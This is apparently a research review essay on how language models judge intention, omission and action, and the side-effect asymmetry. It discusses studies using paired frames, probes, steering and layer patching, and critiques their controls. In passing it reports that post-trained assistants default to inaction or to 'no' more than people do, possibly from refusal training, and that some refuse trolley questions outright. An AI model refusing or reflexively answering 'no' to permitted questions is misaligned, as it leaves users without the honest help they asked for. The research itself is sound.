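The intention ratings are weak evidence too. Both models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating, and their intention ratings correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for permissibility. The stories also vary what causes what, rather than what Noor wants or believes, and the means version includes the phrase "As a means to". A model could have responded to that phrase, which might be one reason GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects here but not in the stories that Nie and colleagues collected.

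Newer models can state the principle. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 permits pulling the lever in a trolley case, partly because the one worker is not a means "in the same direct way" as in other variants. This self-report about one case doesn't establish that the distinction affects the verdict. A researcher would have to test that by changing the case so that the harm is a means instead of a side effect, then checking whether the verdict changes.

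### Models of 2025 and 2026

Sauter and Schirmer improve on the earlier method by computing the same average effect from matched pairs. They took 302 dilemmas in which an agent can break a moral rule and had GPT-4o edit each one in up to three ways. One edit makes the benefit of breaking the rule explicit, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaces strangers with people close to the agent, so that "hostages" becomes "your family". None of the edits changes the available actions.

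Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules in the original cases shifted about as much as lenient ones. Most models responded more to the spelled-out benefits than to anything else, while the 132 people in a comparison survey responded least to those (8.3 points) and most to close relationships (12.2 points).

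A model's agreement with people on the original cases did not reliably predict whether its shifts resembled theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the original cases, but its shifts for close relationships had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs. OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed on 35% of the cases, yet its shifts for vivid suffering had a correlation of 0.61. The survey covered only 20 scenarios, so small differences between these correlations mean little, but one this large is harder to dismiss.

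Sauter and Schirmer also used steering to change these weights in Llama-3.1-8B, with a direction taken from the differences between the edited and original cases. On 32 new cases, steering against this direction removed the effect of the edits, and steering along it increased the effect. Steering lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points. None of the edits changed what the agent wanted or believed, so the study did not measure how the model weighs intentions, but its method can be used to measure this in current models.

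*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tests 32 models on responsibility and blame, and separates intention from foreknowledge. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that cleaners are in one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building anyway, and the soldier who carries out the order also knows. All three act deliberately, but they differ in what they know and in how free they are to refuse.

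"Intention" here means only that the agent acted deliberately, whether or not the agent wanted the result. This is narrower than Cushman's usage, in which intent combines belief and desire. The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same level as the human judges, out of four, 58% of the time, and its ranking of the agents within a story correlated with theirs at 0.63. The judges were two psychology experts, and the benchmark kept only the questions on which they agreed, so its results are little evidence about the cases that divide people.

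Models may judge responsibility as people do without applying those judgments to decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models identified moral responsibility about as accurately as people but would not act on it when allocating scarce medical resources. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can also reach human-like verdicts while attributing different motives than people do.

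### Intention, or the word "intended"?

Many vignettes state outright what the agent intended or knew, with phrases such as "she intended to hurt him" or "he had no idea". A model could do well on these by treating the word "intended" as a sign that a harsh judgment follows. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* raises the same worry about the word "morally", since a component that changes a model's answer might be responding to that word rather than to the moral content of the case.

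The control varies the word and the intention independently. Jenny's story might have the following versions, with her partner getting burned in each.

| | She means to burn him | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Intended" appears | Jenny intended to burn her partner's hand, so she kept the torch on. | Jenny intended to finish by lunch, so she kept the torch on, unaware that the heat was spreading. |
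| "Intended" doesn't appear | Jenny checked that her partner had taken off his gloves, told him to grip the bar tightly, and kept the torch on. | Jenny wrapped the far end in wet cloth, told her partner to grip it there, and kept the torch on. |

A model that tracks intention should judge the left column more harshly in both rows. A model that reacts only to the word should judge the top row more harshly in both columns. If the model's judgments differ between columns only in the top row, it takes Jenny's intention into account only when the story states it. People need to judge the same four stories, because they may also be less sure of an intention they have to infer.

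Tests of belief need a similar control, and research on false beliefs provides an example. In a standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman made the bag transparent, which removes the false belief but keeps most of the wording. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the change. This may be partly because it didn't infer that the person could see the popcorn, so failing such a test doesn't always mean that a model can't represent beliefs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models now match people on static tests of this kind, and their internal representations of belief can affect their answers, but there is little evidence that they process beliefs as people do.

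Yu and colleagues partly controlled for wording in their experiment. Their stories avoid naming the factors. They trained probes to detect each factor in the hidden states of five open models, then tested the probes on types of scenario they had not seen. The probes detected intention with nearly 90% accuracy in the larger models, where chance is 50%. In the three largest, they generally beat a classifier that used only the words of the story. This makes a simple reaction to vocabulary less likely, but the comparison can't rule out reliance on more complex phrasing.

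They then pushed the hidden states along each probe's direction to see whether the models' judgments changed. Pushing towards intention should raise blame and pushing away should lower it, by more than a random push of the same size. Intention passed this test for both responsibility and blame in all five models, at layers 60% and 80% of the way through. Foreknowledge, the factor closest to Cushman's "belief", affected both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Belief explained half of the variation in people's blame ratings, so this is some reason to doubt that the Qwen models assign blame as people do. But the test doesn't measure how much weight a model gives each factor, and the five models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

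## Why do models prefer inaction more strongly than people?

In Fränken and colleagues' stories, GPT-4 rated harmful action and harmful omission as about equally permissible. Models behave differently when they have to choose between acting and not acting, or advise someone facing that choice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared assistants with people on such choices and found that the assistants usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. The study also compared an assistant with its base model, which gives some evidence about where the preference comes from.

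### Four studies of people and assistants

In the first study, a representative US sample of 285 people and four assistants (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) considered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and whistleblowing (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of the group.

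In the moral dilemmas, the assistants favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. If the only difference were that the assistants were stricter about rules, they should have favoured action when inaction broke the rule.

The assistants show the same preference for inaction in collective action problems. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The assistants also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it didn't, as when someone can help others by staying in a job they hate. That makes the assistants altruistic in roughly 75% of cases across both versions. They seem to have preferred both altruism and inaction, and the two preferences added up when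 altruism required no action and cancelled out when it did.

The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice required a different answer. Most of the assistants favoured the answer "no", so they reversed their advice when the question was reversed. The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media gives the average gap between "yes" and "no" as 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four assistants. The assistants again preferred inaction, but Dolan writes that people did not, which suggests that the assistants weren't simply exaggerating a bias of the human participants in these everyday cases.

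The fourth study used three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version that Meta post-trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on human choices. Only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". All three versions share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference. Centaur also had further training but didn't develop strong biases, which counts against the idea that any further training would produce them. Cheung and colleagues therefore attribute the biases to something specific to chatbot training.

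Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He added that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect such biases. For example, one rater may find "No, I wouldn't" a sensible reply to a question, and another may find it a sensible reply to the opposite question, without either of them seeing the contradiction.

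The comparison covers only one model family, and a base model that doesn't handle the question well may split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no", which would look like an absence of bias. Instruction training may also have brought out a tendency already present after pretraining, as Itzhak and colleagues suggest it can. The fourth study is therefore good evidence that Llama 3.1 shows these biases because of its chatbot training, but weaker evidence that the training created them.

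### How rewording separates inaction from "no"

The two biases are easy to confuse because people usually ask whether someone will do something, so "no" means inaction. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. The table extends this example to two situations, with two questions about each.

| Situation | Question | Prefers to help | Prefers inaction | Prefers the word "no" |
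|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first and third questions are paired frames. Someone who cares only about helping gives them different answers. Someone who prefers inaction says "no" to both, but so does someone who prefers the word "no". To tell those two apart, a researcher needs the second and fourth questions, where inaction means "yes".

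Suppose a model says "no" to the four questions 80%, 60%, 80% and 60% of the time, an average of 70%. It then chooses to help 20%, 60%, 80% and 40% of the time, an average of 50%, so it has no preference about the outcome. It chooses inaction 80%, 40%, 80% and 40% of the time, an average of 60%. Its preference for "no" is therefore twice as strong as its preference for inaction (20 points above an even split, compared with 10). A researcher who asked only the first and third questions would find that the model chose inaction 80% of the time.

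### The injured deer

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) applied paired frames on a larger scale. In one of their cases, you hit a deer while driving through a forest, and it lies on the road in pain. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In the action frame, the friend will euthanise the deer only if you say so, and the question is whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the omission frame, the friend will euthanise it unless you object, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first frame and lets it die quickly in the second.

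Lee and colleagues built the benchmark from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an existing collection. They had GPT-5 rewrite each dilemma as a pair, which gave 657 usable pairs. A smaller model then answered each pair in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. The researchers kept the 218 pairs for which at least two of these philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes, partly because earlier research had found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the risk was ambiguous.

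They then sorted each tested model's answers to a pair into three groups and calculated a rate for each:

- omission bias rate = pairs with "no" to both questions ÷ all pairs
- action bias rate = pairs with "yes" to both ÷ all pairs
- frame-consistent rate = pairs with one "yes" and one "no" ÷ all pairs

A model that answers one "yes" and one "no" has chosen the same outcome in both frames. The three rates add up to 1, apart from rounding.

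Google's Gemma-3-12B said "no" to both questions in 120 of the 218 pairs (55.0%), said "yes" to both in 2 (0.9%), and chose a consistent outcome in 96 (44.0%). Gemini-2.0-Flash, another Google model, gave usable answers to 207 pairs. It said "no" to both questions in 13 of them (6.3%), said "yes" to both in 47 (22.7%), and chose a consistent outcome in 147 (71.0%). Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest omission bias of the eight models in the main test, but it also had the highest action bias, and it changed its preferred outcome between frames in 29% of pairs.

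Gemma answered "no" 77% of the time overall. A model that answered "no" at random at that rate would score 0.593, 0.053 and 0.354 on average. Gemma did somewhat better, but the outcome seems to have had only a modest influence on its answers in these dilemmas.

These rates come from unusually contested dilemmas. Across the eight models, the omission bias rate averaged about 0.30 on those dilemmas and 0.17 on a random sample of all 657. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so the claim that models prefer inaction *more* than people rests on Cheung and colleagues' studies. The two sets of results are not fully consistent. GPT-4o was one of the assistants in Cheung and colleagues' studies, but on OMIT it answered "yes" to both questions slightly more often than "no" to both (0.087 and 0.060).

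### Does OMIT measure inaction?

In both of OMIT's frames, the question is whether the agent will intervene, so the answer that favors inaction is always "no". These frames match the first and third questions in the roommate table. Answering "no" in both frames could come from a preference for inaction, for the word "no", or for both.

Nothing in the paper's appendices distinguishes between these explanations. Lee and colleagues checked that neither the length of the dilemmas nor the amount of harm in them could explain why contested cases produced more double "no"s. Their instructions to GPT-5 also ruled out a boss or other superior as the person about to act, because a model might say "no" to intervening out of deference. One of their prompts told models to state a moral principle without using "yes" or "no", but the models still had to give one of those words as their final answer. They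 never asked a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" would mean inaction.

There is independent evidence that the choice between the words "yes" and "no" strongly affects at least one model's answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten recent models and varied both the question (whether the model approved or opposed a course of action) and the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the course with the greater overall benefit 91 percentage points less often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Huang's estimates imply a gap of 49 points with "no" printed first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the effect of the word, and the order adds or subtracts 21 points. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral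 labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting things.

On OMIT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to both questions in 39 pairs and "yes" to both in only one. OMIT's instructions listed "yes" before "no", the order in which Huang found the larger gap. So those 39 pairs may reflect a bias toward the word "no" more than any reluctance to act.

Huang also found that the wording mattered most in dilemmas where a model had no strong preference between the options. This offers another explanation for the higher omission bias in OMIT's contested cases. Moral difficulty may make models avoid acting, as Lee and colleagues suppose, or it may weaken their preference between the options, so that a bias toward answering "no" has more effect.

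Not all newer models are biased towards "no". GPT-5.6-Luna, tested at its lowest reasoning setting, had no clear preference between "yes" and "no", but it markedly preferred the affirmative answer when the labels were neutral (0.42, where the maximum is 1). Huang didn't measure omission bias, so it is unclear how much these newer models prefer inaction once the wording is balanced.

### Model size and moral principles

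Larger models had lower omission bias in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. The rate fell from 0.550 to 0.298 between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, from 0.491 to 0.110 between the 8- and 70-billion versions of Llama, and from 0.274 to 0.165 between the 9- and 27-billion versions of Qwen. The larger versions' action bias stayed below 0.05, and their rate of consistent choices rose to 0.656 for Gemma, 0.844 for Llama and 0.821 for Qwen, so they hadn't simply switched to saying "yes" to everything.

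The likely explanation is that larger models keep better track of which outcome follows from which answer. That would weaken the effect of a preference for "no" as well as one for inaction, so the trend doesn't help distinguish the two preferences. Lee and colleagues also warn against treating the trend as a general law, since models in the same family may differ in training as well as size. Five other models, some much newer, still had omission bias rates between 0.060 and 0.252.

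The researchers also tried four prompts that made the eight models write something before their final answer. These are the average results.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
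| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Asking models to state a principle first reduced omission bias on average, but asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it more. The difference is mostly due to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose omission bias rose from 0.491 to 0.896 when it had to state a principle. Without that model, the average falls from 0.273 to 0.109 with a principle and to 0.106 with step-by-step reasoning, so the two prompts work about equally well.

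Both prompts that backfired asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that models start with a hasty preference for inaction and then use the rest of the text to justify it. Something similar may happen outside ethics. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompts meant to counter a group of judgement biases, including a preference for the status quo, made those biases slightly worse.

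It is less clear that the successful prompts work because of principles. Lee and colleagues looked at 517 cases in which a model had said "no" to both questions and then tried again with step-by-step reasoning. In 270 of them it moved to a consistent choice, in 174 it still said "no" twice, and in 73 it switched to saying "yes" twice. Talk of duties or principles appeared in 61% of the first group and 45% of the second, which fits their explanation. But it also appeared in 62% of the third group, where the model's answers were still inconsistent.

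### Human causes and model causes

People's omission bias is large. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* estimated, in an early meta-analysis of 21 samples, that the average gap between judgments of harmful action and harmful inaction was 0.80 standard deviations. Psychologists have offered several explanations for the bias, which have different implications for models.

Perhaps the most natural explanation is causal responsibility. In the tennis story, John helps to cause Lendl's allergic reaction if he recommends the dressing, but if he says nothing, Lendl's own order causes it. A model could in principle draw the same distinction. But a view about who caused a harm should not depend on whether the model has to express it with "yes" or "no", so causal responsibility can't explain the second bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

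Another explanation is that social norms forbid doing harm more strictly than they require preventing it. This doesn't explain the assistants' behavior well, because they preferred inaction even when acting broke no moral rule. They also preferred it in everyday dilemmas, where people did not.

A third explanation is that people expect to regret a harmful action more than a harmful omission. The evidence for this is mixed. In Jamison and colleagues' replication of the tennis story, participants thought that harmful inaction would cause slightly more regret than harmful action (by 0.18 to 0.26 standard deviations). A model might still have learned from human writing that people regret acting, but then its base version should have shown some sign of the bias.

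The same difficulty applies to the idea that models exaggerate human biases in general, a tendency that *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* describes across a growing body of work. This idea is especially poor at explaining the bias towards "no", because people barely have that bias. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, list it among the biases that researchers have found only in language models.

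Post-training offers two more promising candidates. One is caution. Raters may prefer an assistant that doesn't push people into drastic steps, perhaps because doing nothing looks neutral. Dentella and colleagues point out that it isn't: a self-driving car that stays on course towards three pedestrians, when it could swerve and hit one, has also made a moral choice. The other candidate is refusal training, in which a model learns to decline harmful requests. "Will you have your friend euthanise the deer?" looks a little like such a request, and a model with a habit of declining might say "no" without weighing the case. (Some assistants also refuse to answer trolley questions at all, which is a separate problem.)

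Caution should make a model prefer inaction even when that means answering "yes", while refusal training should mainly make it prefer answering "no". Cheung and colleagues found both preferences in the Llama chatbot, but neither was strong in its base model. This makes post-training a more likely explanation than the human causes, and caution and refusal training may both contribute. Nobody has yet tested this directly. That would require post-training the same base model with and without refusal examples, then asking both resulting models all four versions of each question.

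The human causes may still affect models indirectly. Raters have omission bias too, and may reward advice that fits it. Post-training could then exaggerate the bias. If 60% of raters prefer the reply that recommends inaction, a model that learns to give the preferred reply may give it nearly every time. The assistant's preference would then come from people's feelings about causation, norms or regret, even though the model doesn't compute anything like those feelings.

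The preference for inaction may also not be specifically moral. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment in which people and models played a game with one option already selected. People kept that option about 88% of the time, and several models kept it more often. None of the options harmed anyone, so neither responsibility for harm nor a norm against it can explain the models' choices in this game.

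## Where does the side-effect asymmetry in models come from?

Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in a Llama chatbot but not in its base model. The side-effect asymmetry seems to follow the same pattern. Researchers have tried to remove it by intervening inside the models. They took a while to show that models had the asymmetry at all, because an early test produced answers with almost no variation.

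### The GPT-3.5 replication

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology studies. For Knobe's chairman story, they collected 520 answers about the harmful programme and 520 about the helpful one, at temperature 1. They asked about the chairman's intention and how much blame or praise he deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

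Every run gave the harmful chairman the maximum blame, and 99.2% of runs gave the helpful chairman the maximum praise. People in Many Labs 2 had averaged 6.03 for blame and 2.54 for praise. The planned test compares the difference between the two averages with the spread of the answers, so it could not be run because the blame ratings had no spread. The same problem prevented the planned analysis in five other experiments. Park and colleagues call this lack of variation the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

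They then listed the answer options in reverse order. The model still assigned maximum blame in 93.7% of runs, but it now gave the helpful chairman no praise in 96.3%. Their counts imply that average blame exceeded average praise by 0.04 points in the original order and 5.41 points in the reversed order, compared with 3.49 for people. The order of the options therefore determined whether the model showed almost no asymmetry or a much larger one than people do. In both orders, nearly all the praise ratings fell on the last option, so the model seems to have had a stable answer about blame but not about praise.

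Newer assistants reproduce Knobe's result more reliably. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, ran 12 classic experiments on ten recent models, including Knobe's chairman story and a similar military one. They first converted each set of data into a probability that the effect exists, and then calculated

agreement = p(people) × p(model) + (1 − p(people)) × (1 − p(model))

The score is close to 1 if both sets of data clearly show the effect or both clearly don't. An adjustment gives a reversed effect a score near zero. In a check, four of the models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's stories, whereas all ten models averaged 0.397 over all 12 experiments. The score does not depend on the size of the effect, so an asymmetry much larger than the human one would score just as well as a human-sized one. All ten models are post-trained, so their answers can't show which stage of training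 the asymmetry comes from.

### Before and after post-training

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 80 scenarios from earlier research on people, 40 with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates, from 0 to 10, whether Bill caused their deaths intentionally.

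Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the 283 participants in an earlier human study. The temperature varied randomly between 0.85 and 1.15 to make the answers more diverse. The researchers subtracted the average rating for good side effects from the average for bad ones. They did this for three main pairs of models and then for three more pairs of different sizes. The human figures come from 22 people who judged 20 of the scenarios.

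| | Base: bad | Base: good | Base: gap | Post-trained: bad | Post-trained: good | Post-trained: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
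| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

People rated bad side effects 7.62 and good ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Compared with that gap, the asymmetry is weak or absent in all six base models, and post-training greatly increases it in every pair of base and post-trained models. The increase appears in models from three companies, so it doesn't seem to depend on one company's methods.

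Judged only by the gap between their ratings for bad and good side effects, some models look more human than they are. Gemma-2-9B's gap of 3.83 is close to the human gap of 3.15, but the model rated good side effects 6.09, on the "intentional" side of the scale, while people rated them 4.47. In five of the six pairs, post-training raised the ratings for good side effects as well as bad ones. It lowered them only in Gemma-2-27B, which ended up with an asymmetry almost twice the human size.

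Raimondi and colleagues suggest that larger models acquire a stronger bias. The gap does grow with size in the Gemma family (3.08, 3.83, 6.07), but it is nearly the same in the two Llama models, even though one is eight times as large as the other. The statistical tests also treat the 283 runs, rather than the scenarios, as the sample, so they don't show that the gap would recur with new scenarios.

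### Do the base models really lack the asymmetry?

A small gap could mean that a base model treats good and bad side effects as equally intentional, or that it can't use the scale. If a model's ratings didn't depend on the story, its gap would be about zero and its average would probably be somewhere in the middle of the scale, as the base models' averages are.

One way to test whether a model can use the rating scale would be to add cases with obvious answers. For example, Bill might build the gadget in order to kill babies, or it might kill them because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. A model that can use the scale should rate the first case near 10 and the second near 0. If a base model rates both around 5, its small gap for side effects isn't evidence for or against the asymmetry. The study reports no such check.

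Another way is to ask a yes-or-no question and measure the probabilities of the two words. Imagine a base model with these probabilities after the question "Did he do it intentionally?":

| | P("Yes") | P("No") | "Yes" as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chairman harms the environment | 0.06 | 0.03 | 67% |
| The chairman helps the environment | 0.03 | 0.06 | 33% |

The probabilities would show an asymmetry of 34 percentage points, even though the model would usually continue with neither word and its written answers might look useless. A general bias towards "yes" couldn't produce this asymmetry on its own, because it would affect both stories. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares base and tuned models with a similar measure, the log-probability of a preferred reply minus that of a rejected one. This measure can score a base model without requiring the model to produce a rating.

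Base models' answers don't always reflect what the models represent internally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, asking them, among other things, whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. A probe could read the truth from every model's hidden states with near-perfect accuracy, but several base models did not use that information in their answers until they were post-trained. Base models might likewise distinguish good from bad side effects internally without the difference affecting their ratings.

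Raimondi and colleagues looked inside the models for such a difference. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt over the bad scenarios, did the same for the good ones, and subtracted. The differences were small throughout the base models and large in the middle and later layers of the post-trained ones. But the model is about to produce its rating at the last token, so a model that gives different ratings must have different hidden states there by the final layer. The comparison therefore largely repeats the behavioural result. It can't rule out that a base model represents the distinction earlier in the prompt, at the tokens about the babies.

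Their explanation is less extreme than their claim that models learn the bias in post-training. They suggest that models already had the asymmetry in a suppressed form, because human text carries it, and that post-training amplified it by rewarding consistent evaluations. Itzhak and colleagues call such a hidden tendency a "latent" bias and the bias in a model's answers an "observed" bias. The ratings measure only the observed bias.

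### How layer patching works

To find out where the asymmetry arises in the post-trained models, Raimondi and colleagues combined each one with its base model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Give the base model a scenario and save its hidden states after that layer.
3. Insert these into the post-trained model, replacing its own hidden states at the same layer.
4. Run the post-trained model's remaining layers and record the rating.
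5. Do this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap between bad and good side effects.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for every other layer.

Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers conclude that a small set of middle and late layers encodes the bias, and that patching just one of them removes it.

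The researchers also checked whether patching damaged the models' other abilities. In each model, they chose a fairly central layer with a low gap and ran four standard benchmarks. Average scores fell by 1.1 percentage points for Llama, 0.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma. The researchers compare the method to surgery, but some individual scores changed more than these averages. Here are the scores, in percent, on MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

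| | Base | Post-trained | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |

On MMLU, all three patched models scored within about one point of their base models. Mistral also lost almost ten points on TruthfulQA, but gains on MMLU and one other benchmark kept its average nearly unchanged. So patching removed a moral bias and also undid much of what post-training had changed.

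### Why the gap was bound to shrink

This makes sense given how the procedure works. Everything that the later layers compute depends on the hidden states they receive. If h(x) is the base model's full set of hidden states after layer *l* for scenario x, and F stands for the post-trained model's layers after *l*, then

patched rating = F(h(x))

This formula doesn't include the post-trained model's own layers up to *l*, so the procedure discards everything that model computed up to that point rather than replacing just one layer. The base model's lower layers then feed the post-trained model's upper layers, and Laubrock calls this hybrid arrangement model stitching.

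If the patch comes at the very beginning, the post-trained model does nearly all the computation and should keep its own gap. If it comes after the last layer, the base model has done nearly all the computation, so the gap must be close to the base model's. The gap therefore has to shrink somewhere in between. The same would be true of any difference between the two models. If post-training had taught the model to answer in French, patching at some layer would make it stop, but that wouldn't show that the layer contained a mechanism for French.

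We learn more from where the gap shrinks as the base model supplies more of the layers. Suppose Gemma's gap were still 3.8 when the base model supplied the first 10 layers but fell to 0.5 when it supplied the first 15. The asymmetry would then depend on something that post-training changed in layers 11 to 15. That could be a mechanism for judging harm or the ability to follow the instruction about the scale.

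On this reasoning, the results don't fit the conclusion about middle and late layers very well. Llama has 32 layers, and patching at layer 11 was enough to make the gap small. All the later layers were still post-trained, yet they didn't produce the asymmetry from the base model's hidden states. This suggests that post-training made a necessary change in the first third of the model, even though its effects on the hidden states are most visible later. Laubrock also found that weights in the early layers were responsible for the change in a different judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that patching activations between models shows how information flows and what restores a behaviour, but finding the source also requires evidence from the weights.

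A gap of zero could also mean that the hybrid no longer judges the scenarios, since its upper layers may be unable to process hidden states from another model. A hybrid that rated every scenario 5, for example, would have no gap. The patched gap was smaller than the base model's in both Llama (0.00 compared with 0.24) and Gemma (0.03 compared with 0.51), so patching did more than restore the base model's behaviour. Reporting the lowest gap out of dozens of layers also makes a result near zero more likely. The average ratings for good and bad side effects would help to distinguish unbiased judgment from a failure to judge.

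### Better controls

A natural addition is the reverse patch, which copies hidden states from the post-trained model into the base model. If the asymmetry appears, those hidden states are enough to produce it. But copying all of them has the same flaw as before, because at a late enough layer the asymmetry would have to appear. Success with a small patch is much better evidence, because a small patch can fail. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than moral judgment, copied only part of a fine-tuned model's activity into its base model. Copying one set of coordinates barely helped, raising accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying 16 directions along which the two models differed gave the base model about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

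Researchers can also patch only certain positions in the prompt. Laubrock swapped hidden states either at the text the model was judging or at the question after it. From the middle layers onward, only the hidden states after the text transferred the effect of post-training on judgments of authorship. If the side-effect asymmetry behaved the same way, post-training would mainly have changed how the model turns its understanding of the story into a rating. If patching the words about the babies removed the asymmetry, post-training would probably have changed how the model represents the harm.

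Another option is to patch activations within the post-trained model, copying them from the prompt where the chairman harms to the one where he helps. Unlike copying from the base model, this would preserve the model's ability to follow instructions and use a rating scale. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates why the choice of prompts matters with a prompt about the location of the Colosseum. Copying from a prompt about the Louvre changes the landmark but keeps the language, while copying from an Italian version changes only the language.

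Researchers could use non-moral questions to test whether a patch specifically affects moral judgment. The model might rate from 0 to 10 how heavy a piano and a pillow are, or how likely each chairman's programme was to make a profit. If the patch that removes the asymmetry also removes the difference between the piano and the pillow, it has probably damaged the model's use of the scale. The strongest evidence for a moral mechanism would be a patch that removes the asymmetry but leaves ordinary comparisons and judgments of obvious moral cases intact.

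*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that restoring several neighbouring layers together made an effect look more localised than restoring them one at a time. A claim that a few layers encode a bias is therefore better supported if it holds under both methods.

### What this means for the four readings

The results favour post-training as the reason these assistants visibly show the asymmetry, but they are weaker evidence that post-training created it. In the earlier illustrative calculation, finding no effect in the base model raised the probability of the post-training explanation from 26% to 51%.

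But if the base model may be unable to use the rating scale, a null result is likely under all four explanations. Suppose its probability is 0.7 under shared processing, 0.6 under absorbed text, 0.9 under post-training and 0.75 under demand. A null result would then raise the probability of the post-training explanation only to about 31%, with shared processing at 24%, absorbed text at 21% and demand at 23%. Checking the base models with obvious cases and word probabilities would take little work and could change the conclusion a good deal.

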